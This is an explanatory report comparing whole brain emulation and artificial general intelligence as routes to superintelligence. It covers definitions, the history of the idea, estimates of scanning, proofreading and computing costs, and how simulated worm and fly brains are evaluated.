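# Whole brain emulation versus artificial general intelligence as routes to superintelligence

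## Two routes to superintelligence and the question of which comes first

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Writers who expect machines to reach that level have mostly discussed two routes. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that people design or train until it matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and then improve further, perhaps with its own help. The other is whole brain emulation, which involves scanning a human brain in fine detail, building a computer model of the whole brain from the scan, and running it. Each running copy is called an emulation (some authors say "upload" or "em"). It would think much as the original person did, but its owners could copy it, speed it up or alter it.

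Most writers expect AGI to arrive before whole brain emulation. Emulation comes up mainly when they ask whether it would arrive first, and then lead to superintelligence, if AGI research stalled for years or decades while microscopy, neuroscience and computing kept advancing. Authors who seem to disagree about this are sometimes only using terms differently, so the terms need to be defined first.

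### What the terms cover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a broader definition, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarises as cognitive performance far above the human level in virtually every domain that matters. Both definitions concern performance, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. A later post in the same reading group, *Superintelligence 27*, raises the possibility that emulations would think no better than humans, only faster and in greater numbers. Whether a very fast copy of a good engineer counts as superintelligent depends partly on the definition, and the answer affects how soon emulation could lead to superintelligence.

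Human-level machine intelligence is a milestone below superintelligence. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom used the term for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The term is useful because it covers both AGI and emulations.

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where one program mimics another machine by reproducing its low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical report that set the vocabulary, distinguishes emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain's state x(t) changes under inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), rule of change F and output function G. The model *simulates* the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some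 tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F also equals f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner workings do, and not merely through a convenient choice of G.

Taken strictly, this definition would exclude brains, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, since the original might then have behaved the same way.

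*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. The report counts a model as "whole" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. It treats accuracy separately, so a model can be an emulation and still be a poor one.

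Sandberg and Bostrom list grades of success for human brain emulation, from a parts list of the brain up to a copy that is conscious and is, in some philosophical sense, the same person. For superintelligence, the useful grade is what they call "social role-fit" emulation, a copy that can fill a human role such as a normal job. A copy that does a physicist's work can speed up physics whether or not it feels anything. The interviewer in *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview with a neuroscientist who has long worked on emulation, adopted the same standard to set consciousness and personal identity aside.

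### The middle case: AI that borrows from the brain

Two categories are too few, because engineers can learn from brains without copying one. Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divides the field into three paths:

| Eth's term | What gets built | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AGI | Intelligence from algorithms that programmers devise | Computing hardware and AI research |
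| Neuromorphic AGI | A new system that takes over key features of the brain's architecture | Hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain |
| Whole brain emulation | A model of one particular person's brain | More hardware, and knowledge of the brain in detail |

Eth calls all three AGI. This report excludes copies of particular brains from that term and calls his neuromorphic AGI "brain-inspired AI". The definition affects which route counts as first. If neuroscientists discover a useful principle partway through trying to copy a brain, and AI engineers use it to build a human-level system, then AGI has come first, even though emulation research supplied the idea.

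The boundaries between these approaches are not sharp. Eth places a model of a generic human brain, one that copies no particular person, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. In the comments on Grace's reading-group post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum from drawing principles out of brains to copying them in detail, with useful results available all along it. Bostrom expected that cruder technology would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone achieved a faithful copy. Such a mind still counts as an emulation, though a bad one, if its builders worked from the measured structure of one whole brain.

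### Technology against insight

The case for taking emulation seriously as a rival to AGI rests on Bostrom's claim in the 2014 article that emulation would need very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". He outlined a procedure that does not require anyone to know what intelligence is. Technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software extracts the map of connections. Modellers combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a sufficiently powerful computer.

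Sandberg and Bostrom likewise hypothesise that a database of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it. For example, if synchronised oscillations turn out to bind features into a single perception, a modeller who gets the neurons and their connections right will reproduce the oscillations without having known that they were important.

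AGI has no comparable list of steps. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the necessary technologies did not yet exist. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that somebody would soon find the right idea for AI and program it on an ordinary computer. Such an insight could come next year or not for a century. Sandberg and Bostrom had complained in 2008 that AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success, whereas for emulation one can at least estimate the resolution, storage and computing power required.

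Both halves of the contrast need qualifying. AGI may depend as much on long, expensive engineering as on a flash of insight, and AI research has acquired measured trends of its own since 2008. On the emulation side, the 2008 report acknowledges that the job "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", since researchers need theories to determine which data are relevant. Koene, who attended the workshop behind the report, was more critical. He told MIRI that those involved pretty much agreed it was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data and skipped system identification, which is working out the rules by which an unknown system operates. Even a perfect wiring diagram does not show how each component responds to a signal. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, along with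 determining which biological details a faithful emulation must include.

Some critics reject the contrast. The Conversation's *Why you'll never be able to upload your brain to the cloud* argues that talk of uploading makes no sense without a major breakthrough in understanding how the brain works. Linssen and Koene's (2025) *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* replies, in effect, that there is no fundamental reason why a simulation could not integrate enough biophysical detail to behave indistinguishably from a person's brain. The two positions are more compatible than they look, since emulation could be possible in principle and still depend on science that nobody has done.

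A narrower version of Bostrom's claim still holds. Emulation does need discoveries about neurons and synapses, but researchers can look for them through experiments on worms, flies and fish. If AGI proves hard, it may need a discovery about intelligence in general, and nobody knows which experiment would produce one.

Emulation is the natural fallback if AGI research stalls because an idea is missing. Lacking that idea would not slow progress in microscopes or computer chips, and researchers could still copy the human brain, a working example of general intelligence. Each year of the stall would then favour emulation. The argument weakens quickly if whatever stalled AGI also stalls emulation, as a collapse in chip production would, or if working out the rules inside the neuron also requires a conceptual leap.

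Some authors see emulation as more than a fallback. *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on the prospects of emulation, opens by noting that people have proposed it as the most promising route to human-level AI. A survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to Grace, the groups surveyed gave very similar answers except on emulation, which was chosen by 46% of participants at AGI conferences and a striking 0% of the group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors. Respondents could choose several approaches, and the question was about contributions, so the 46% is not a forecast that emulation will come first.

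### From Hanson to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked the conditional question in its modern form in *If Uploads Come First*. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. Economic growth would then deliver computers as powerful as a human brain well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. If scientists had meanwhile learned to model small brain units "well enough", they could take a brain apart, record each unit with its state and connections, and run the combined model. Hanson compared this to porting software, which a programmer can move to a new machine without understanding it if she understands the language it was written in.

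He was open about how much depended on the premise. A footnote describes the difficulty of AI as his impression from nine years in the field and adds that many AI researchers disagree. Most of the essay concerns what would follow from the premise, chiefly a population explosion of copies and falling wages. Hanson also wrote that the upload era may end once human-level AI arrives at a competitive hardware cost. He therefore treated emulation as a stage before AGI rather than a permanent alternative to it.

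Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report examined whether whole brain emulation was feasible. It grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, which Hanson also attended, and deliberately left out social consequences and the philosophy of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom asked what scanning, interpretation and computing an emulation would require, and when those might exist. The race with AI appears mostly as a reason for forecasting, since predicted dates would allow an estimate of the risk that another technology would overtake emulation.

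Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the two inquiries together. It treats AI and emulation as two of five routes, alongside biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people and organisations. It also widened the question beyond which comes first, by taking up a problem that Hanson's essay had only touched on. If emulations come first, AI may still follow, and the world would then go through a second transition.

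### Three meanings of "main route"

People who call emulation the main route to superintelligence may mean any of three things.

They may mean that an emulation will be the first human-level machine intelligence, which would be true even if emulation arrived only a week before AGI.

They may mean that an emulation will be the first machine to become superintelligent. This is a stronger claim, because emulations would have to get from human level to far beyond it before any AGI did, including an AGI that they had helped to build. Eth doubts that emulations would keep the lead for long, because the architecture of the human brain limits how far anyone can improve them, while a system designed from scratch has no such limit.

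Or they may mean that emulations will be the main cause of superintelligence, whoever reaches it. For example, a team of fast emulated researchers might build an AGI that surpasses them. On this reading, the claim is true if superintelligence would have come much later, or not at all, without the emulations.

The claims come apart in fairly ordinary scenarios:

| Scenario | Emulation first to human level? | Emulation first to superintelligence? | Emulation the main cause? |
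|---|---|---|---|
| AGI stalls for a century; emulations improve themselves until they far exceed any human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emulations arrive during a stall and, within a few years, design an AGI that becomes superintelligent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emulation arrives a year before an AGI that was nearly finished anyway | Yes | No | No |
| AGI reaches human level and sticks there; emulations arrive later and overtake it | No | Yes | Arguable, if AGI labour built the scanners |

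The third row is the one people forget. Emulation could arrive first and still change nothing if its lead is short, so a forecast that gives it some chance of arriving first doesn't imply that it will matter. Eth makes a related observation about Hanson's emulation-dominated economy, which would need a long lead. Emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers, and the economy would have to settle around them, before anyone built AGI, even though the emulations themselves could work on it.

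### The judgements to make, in order

Judging which route will come first requires knowing how much of a brain's structure and behaviour a working emulation must capture, and what instruments and computers that takes. Forecasts for emulation depend on these requirements because it can't arrive until the slowest of them is met.

Which route comes first depends partly on how likely AGI research is to stall short of human level, for how long, and for what reason. The reason matters because a ban, a shortage of money and a missing idea would affect emulation differently. The two fields also interact. AI tools already help to trace neurons, and brain research can feed back into AI, so it would be a mistake to estimate a date for each separately and simply compare them.

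One can then try to estimate a probability, and should state which of the three claims it applies to. Next come the consequences of a first human emulation, including what it would lead to, how fast, and whether AGI would soon follow. Policy comes last because whether anyone should speed emulation up depends on how likely the effort is to change which technology arrives first, and on whether the new order would be safer.

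## Working out what emulating a human brain would take

An emulation requires a scan of one particular brain and a set of rules for running what the scan recorded. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the learned numbers that make one trained network behave differently from another. The memo uses the word "functionalization" for working out the rules, which describe how neurons compute and how they change over time.

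Zanichelli and colleagues supply most of the underlying measurements, and the memo extends them to human scale. The memo's own figures are rough. Its author calculated them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain most of the calculations.

### Preserving, cutting and imaging the brain

Mapping a brain at this level of detail destroys it. Technicians pump chemicals through the tissue at death to preserve its structure, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for the equipment. If a scan misses a protein that turns out to matter, or a preparation step spoils one region, researchers cannot recover that information. The memo therefore assumes that they would scan at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before attempting a human one.

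The brain would have to be scanned at very fine resolution. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the gap between the two cells that meet there is only 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, connectomics researchers usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

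Electron microscopy avoids this problem by using electrons instead of light. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up, slice it into sections typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, image each section and stack the images. Some machines instead shave the surface off a block of tissue and image what lies underneath. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 beams that scan side by side.

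Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a standard light microscope can pick out details that would otherwise be far too small. Technicians embed a piece of tissue in a gel, treat it so that its proteins can move apart, and add water. The gel swells and carries the proteins with it. After a second round of expansion, the tissue may be 16 to 24 times its original size in each direction. LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, is the most advanced version for tracing dense wiring.

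| | Electron microscopy (91-beam machines) | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Finer than necessary within a section; section thickness limits depth | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth |
| Effective speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Equipment cost | $0.5–10 million per instrument, and about as much again in maintenance over 3–5 years | A standard confocal microscope, at a few hundred thousand dollars (memo's figure) |
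| Molecular information | Very little | Labels for synapse types and gap junctions in the same images |

The last row may matter most. Two synapses can look identical under an electron microscope but respond differently to the same signal because they carry different receptors. Fluorescent antibodies can reveal the difference in expanded tissue. According to the memo, this works for four to six kinds of molecule in one imaging pass and up to 20 over several rounds of staining, with each round adding time and cost. The LICONN team partly got around this by training a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural images alone.

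Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that one speaker, David Dalrymple, thought electron microscopy with lipid staining would not work. He thought expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies might identify synaptic receptors. Electron microscopy has produced nearly all existing synapse-level wiring maps, so he is betting on the newer method, which is reasonable if the rules for simulating a brain turn out to depend on its molecules.

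### How many microscopes a human brain would need

The electron-microscopy estimate starts from a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels of 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the 91-beam machines, each running day and night at an effective 200 million voxels a second, would need roughly four years to image it, or 80 microscope-years in total. This scan is a projection, although the memo describes it as completed. When the 2025 report appeared, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre.

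*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at around 1,200,000 cubic millimetres, or 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Multiplying the mouse's 80 microscope-years by 2,400 gives 192,000, or 190,000 as rounded in the memo. Scaling by the number of neurons would wrongly halve the estimate, because a human has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. Volume is the right measure because microscopes also have to scan the tissue between neurons.

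For expansion microscopy the memo starts from LICONN's demonstration, which imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. One microscope working all year at that rate would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. (The electron microscope's lead is about twelvefold in voxels but only fivefold in tissue, because LICONN's voxels are larger.)

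Faster optics could greatly reduce the scanning time. ExA-SPIM, an existing microscope that illuminates a whole plane of the sample at once, records voxels 56 times as fast as the LICONN set-up. At that speed, the 900,000 microscope-years would fall to about 16,000, so 16,000 such instruments could in principle scan a human brain in a year. But ExA-SPIM does not yet resolve enough detail to trace dense wiring, so the lower figure assumes that somebody can pair its speed with LICONN's sample preparation. This pairing is still a proposal, though Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as the clear path to scaling and note that the preparation does not limit the speed.

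Estimates of the cost of scanning a brain, just one step of the process, span about four orders of magnitude. The memo's figures are on the order of $100 billion for electron microscopy and $4 billion for expansion microscopy with the faster optics, plus 1,000 to 2,000 people to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue over a year. Zanichelli and colleagues put the hourly cost of an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000. Even at the lower rate, 190,000 microscope-years would cost more than $1.6 trillion, although a purpose-built plant ought to run more cheaply than today's few specialised facilities. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome told the Foresight Institute workshop that a scan of every synapse in a brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million.

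The memo's appendices also contain errors. One is the size of a one-millimetre block after 16-fold expansion, given as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres, which overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. Another is the assumption that imaging a cubic millimetre takes 6.5 hours, when LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of that volume. Neither error affects the 190,000 or the 16,000, which anyone can check by hand, but both are reasons to be more cautious about the memo's staffing and laboratory figures.

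### Tracing the neurons and correcting the tracing

Images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, by Zanichelli and colleagues' count, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Recent compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing. For the finished map, the memo allows about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, enough to record which cells the synapse joins and its strength, type and position. The whole map would take up roughly two petabytes, about a millionth of the raw data.

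To turn the images into a map, software aligns neighbouring images and decides which voxels belong to the same neuron, and then people check the result. The software can err by splitting one neuron into several pieces or by joining pieces of different neurons. Even rare errors matter, because an axon only one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. In one cubic-millimetre sample of mouse cortex, correcting only the local part of a single large neuron's axon takes about 40 hours of human work.

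Proofreading dominated the best-known estimate for a mammal. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, commissioned a costing of a complete mouse connectome. *Scaling connectomics* concluded that proofreading might take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the day and would cost $7–21 billion. Imaging would cost another $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years. The whole project could last up to 17 years.

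Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, quotes those figures in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and says that they once made emulation seem absurd to him. He now sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. He credits three advances:

- Expansion microscopy allows cheaper light microscopes to replace electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own mixture of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. Software can match two fragments of a neuron by colour even where the fibre between them is damaged or missing.
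- PATHFINDER, an automated proofreading system from Google Research, can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. Its developers reported an 84-fold gain in proofreading throughput.

Most of the saving comes from the second and third. E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit that develops the barcodes, attributes more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to proofreading. It has an interest in a high estimate, but Wellcome's figures broadly support the claim.

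No team has yet combined these advances on a whole brain. PATHFINDER's result comes from high-quality electron-microscope images, not expanded tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues state that whole-brain mapping with barcodes is not currently possible, partly because viruses must carry the barcode genes into the neurons, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The neurons make the marker proteins themselves, so the virus must also reach them while the brain is alive. This is routine in mice, but a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan.

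If PATHFINDER's rate refers to hours of human checking, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours, or some 3,700 working years, down from 100,000. A human brain would need about 2,400 times as much, or nearly nine million working years. Multiplying Schons's $100 million by the same factor gives $240 billion. Human emulation therefore depends on proofreading becoming almost fully automatic. Better AI probably helps more directly with this step than with any other, because the work is pattern recognition and every correction people make provides training data for the next system.

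### Giving each cell a working model

The map shows what connects to what. Modellers then have to assign every neuron and synapse an equation and the numbers to put into it. They start with the forward dynamics, the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds to seconds.

Researchers can choose from a range of neuron models. The simplest in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the cell as a leaky container of electric charge that fires when the charge passes a threshold and then resets. It needs only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, derived from the giant axon of the squid, tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and can take over a thousand operations per millisecond. A finer model divides the cell into compartments, so that a branch can do some computation before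 the signal reaches the cell body. Two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, though some models use thousands. Simulating individual atoms is infeasible at this scale, since even a powerful computer can simulate only microseconds of activity in a tiny patch of membrane.

Synapses can also be modelled in more or less detail. The crudest model gives each connection a fixed strength. A better one, the Tsodyks–Markram model, gives each synapse a store of resources that runs down with use and then recovers, which reproduces how real synapses weaken or strengthen over a few seconds.

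The memo describes forward dynamics as probably tractable, because physiologists have known the basic equations for decades and have tested them against recordings. Choosing the numbers to put into those equations is harder. The largest recordings that distinguish individual cells cover about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain extremely difficult. Modellers will therefore have to infer most of the numbers from structure and molecules. There is some evidence that they can, since one study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength, but the study covers only one property in one brain region. Very different sets of numbers can also reproduce the same recording, so researchers need to stimulate cells and measure what changes, as well as record their activity.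 *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the report, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Researchers also disagree about what a model may leave out. At the Foresight Institute workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet objected that earlier speakers had ignored glia, the non-neuronal cells that he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. He argued that glia contribute to computation and that nobody has adequate models of how. If he's right, emulation would require scanning and simulating more of the brain.

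### Update rules, and why a frozen brain cannot learn

A scan records synapses at one moment, but in a living brain they keep changing. Their strengths change over minutes to hours as a person learns, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones over days to weeks. The update rules govern these slower changes. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network's weights first and then hold them fixed while people use the system, whereas in the brain, thinking changes the same synapses it uses.

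In a model that includes forward dynamics but leaves out the update rules, synapses never change lastingly. The model might still follow a sentence and reply to it, since circulating activity and the brief tiring and strengthening of synapses can hold information for a short while. Once these effects fade, it would retain nothing of the conversation. The memo estimates that such a model could behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. This is a judgement, because nobody has a faithful human-scale model to test. But the inability to form lasting memories follows directly from the design, and it rules out most jobs. A copy of a physicist with this limitation could not remember the morning's result in the afternoon, so it would fail the "social role-fit" standard that matters for superintelligence.

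Most existing models, and most estimates of what emulation requires, leave out the update rules. Researchers have formulas for these rules from laboratory experiments. In the best known, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. These formulas fit the artificial patterns of stimulation used in the experiments, but it's unclear whether they also hold for normal brain activity, which is messier.

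Some evidence suggests that the details matter. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, sleep deprivation disrupts their consolidation, and a small variation in a single gene measurably affects cognitive style. The formulas have no variables for drugs, hormones or lack of sleep. However, people who lose much of their brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that forward dynamics tolerate a good deal of error. According to the memo, slightly wrong update rules would therefore yield a coherent person who gradually drifts away from the original, much as someone might on a long course of medication. The result could be worse if the errors push the model into a state that no living brain can enter.

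### How many measurements the update rules would take

To find the rules by which neurons change, researchers need many records of how a neuron of a given type, in a given state, later changed in response to particular inputs. They can't collect these by watching an intact brain, because the microscopes that resolve individual synapses properly also destroy the tissue. Researchers can therefore observe each neuron only once, either before or after it changes.

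The most direct method is to grow human neurons in dishes from stem cells, stimulate them, wait, chemically fix them and examine their molecules. Each measurement would cost an estimated $30–100, according to the memo. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, much less than a scan. A hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, more than the cheaper version of the scan, and ten billion measurements would cost up to a trillion dollars. More money would not shorten the one to three months that each batch of neurons needs to mature.

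Nobody knows which of these numbers is right, which makes this the largest unknown in the estimate. Scanning estimates rely on uncertain microscope speeds and prices, but the volume of brain to be scanned is known. Here, the number of measurements needed is itself unknown. If there were 1,000 types of neuron and each needed 1,000 combinations of input and waiting time, a million measurements would be enough. If the rules also varied across 100 different chemical surroundings, the total would be 100 million, and it would grow again if neighbouring cell types altered one another's rules. The memo gives a million and 100 million as anchors for a simple case and a complicated one, without favouring either.

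Instead of growing a neuron, researchers could simulate the molecules in a small part of one and watch the synapse change. One such simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which many synapses sit. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 processor-hours and covered only one of the chemical pathways involved. Extending this to the minutes or hours that learning takes would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per measurement, by the memo's figures. Because a simulation shows every intermediate step, each run might be worth 10 to 100 experiments. Even so, experiments remain more cost-effective unless the simulation algorithms improve a great deal.

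Researchers may have to do most of this work only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring and not in their update rules, the same rules would work for every later brain with some adjustment for genetic differences, though each brain would still need its own scan.

### A body and an environment

An emulation without senses or muscles would be in something like permanent sensory deprivation, which harms living brains. Software would therefore have to convert images and sounds into nerve signals, and the emulation's outgoing signals into movement or speech in a simulated world or through a robot.

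Zanichelli and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over how closely an emulation's body must match the original. Motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of particular limbs, and hormones constantly affect mood and drive, so a generic body might impair abilities and alter temperament. But people who lose limbs or replace a failed cochlea with an implant remain themselves, and an emulation that can learn should adapt in the same way. For a copy whose job is research, a roughly adequate body is probably enough if the simulated blood supply carries plausible levels of hormones. Game-like physics engines, which robotics researchers developed for other purposes, can already simulate much of the body's mechanics.

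### Computing power at different levels of detail

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues focus on two cases. The simpler model has integrate-and-fire neurons and basic synapses. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and Tsodyks–Markram synapses, and is simulated in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

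The memo's operation counts for the detailed case come from the report's data repository. Each of 86 billion neurons needs about 3.45 million operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁷ for all of them. Each of 170 trillion synapses needs only 80,000 (eight operations at each of 10,000 steps), but together they need 1.4 × 10¹⁹, about 98% of the total. The total is therefore also about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's website, rounds the human-scale requirement to 10¹⁹.

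Most of that arithmetic is wasted, since cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second on average, and at nearly every step the computer updates a synapse where nothing has happened. An event-driven program leaves each synapse alone until a signal arrives, then calculates its new state in a single update. By the memo's estimate, this cuts the work on synapses by a factor of about 800. The total falls by a factor of perhaps only 10 to 50, because the neurons still need continuous updating and the chips have to pass signals to one another. After an allowance for long-term learning and a reduction for less precise arithmetic, the memo's estimate is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

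| What the computer does | Operations a second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the brain's abilities without copying its biology | About 10¹⁵ | Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate |
| Detailed model with learning, event-driven | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | The memo's rough, AI-assisted estimate |
| Detailed model without long-term learning, every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | The 2025 report's data repository |
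| The same with long-term learning | About 3 × 10¹⁹ | The memo's rough, AI-assisted estimate |
| The most detailed case considered in 2008 | 10³⁰ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

The first row is often misunderstood. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ as the computing power needed to replicate "brain-like competence in a brain-like way". That is a fair benchmark for a system that thinks as well as a person, but it is too low by a factor of at least several hundred for emulating a particular person's neurons, unless someone finds a way to compress a finished emulation.

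### Why memory becomes the limit

Event-driven programs reduce computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. They must still keep every synapse's state in memory, so memory use barely changes. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses occupy 2.7 petabytes. Storing the data needed for long-term learning roughly doubles that, but storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes.

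The memo estimates the hardware needed in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The arithmetic alone would take about 5,000 of them, but holding 3.5 petabytes in memory would take about 44,000. The memo's central estimate is 20,000, and its full range is 10,000 to 40,000. The lower numbers depend on modellers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain model. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the count. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 would hold the 3.5 petabytes.

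Other researchers using different methods reached the same conclusion about the bottleneck. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating the whole human brain, attributes the difficulty to memory size, memory access and communication between processors rather than computation. The imbalance has worsened because processing power has grown faster than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the American supercomputer El Capitan (2024) has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator (2004) but only 540 times the memory.

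The largest attempt so far falls well short of these estimates. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. According to Asimov Press, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has.

Running an emulation faster than a person is harder than running it at all, because every chip must finish simulating one tenth of a millisecond of brain activity before any can begin the next. With 20,000 H100s, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes around 11 microseconds to update them. Ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds for the whole step, including communication. The memo therefore estimates a limit of about five times human speed with current hardware. Using more chips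 would reduce the work each one does, but at a hundred times human speed the step would last one microsecond, about the time a single message takes to cross the network and return.

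## Checking the estimates against emulations of animal brains

Researchers have completely mapped the wiring of a worm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons, and a fruit fly's brain, which has 140,000, and have built running models from both maps. If scanning a brain and simulating the result is a workable method, it should work first on nervous systems this small. Judging whether it has worked is hard, because a virtual animal can walk and feed convincingly for reasons that have little to do with its simulated brain.

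### Telling an emulation from a demonstration

The first step in assessing a lifelike simulated animal is to find out where its behaviour comes from. It may come from the measured wiring, or from parameters that the modellers trained on the task, as in any artificial neural network. It could also come from a controller in the simulated body that already contains a walking routine, which the brain model only has to switch on.

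Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed in 2026 how misleading the result can be. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team connected a simulation of a nematode worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They then used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to fit an artificial neural network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked, but worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training.

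As a simple control, modellers can shuffle the connections at random and rerun the emulation. If the simulated animal still walks, the original wiring was not responsible for the walking.

A good model should also predict the results of experiments that nobody used to build it, such as what an animal will do when a particular neuron is silenced. Matching known behaviour is weaker evidence, since modellers can adjust a model until it fits. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, says a model's neurons should also fire in the same patterns and sequences as the living animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular. A virtual fly would not meet this standard just by finding food faster than a real one.

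An emulation should also learn from experience as the animal would. A more demanding test would be to teach an animal something, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers it. Passing would show that the scan had captured that animal's memories, which distinguish an emulation of a particular brain from a generic model of the species.

### The worm: a wiring diagram without an emulation

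In 1986, biologists published a map of the 302 neurons in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode one millimetre long. Nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn considers this the best argument against uploading, because if structure were enough to reproduce behaviour, we should know by now exactly how the worm operates.

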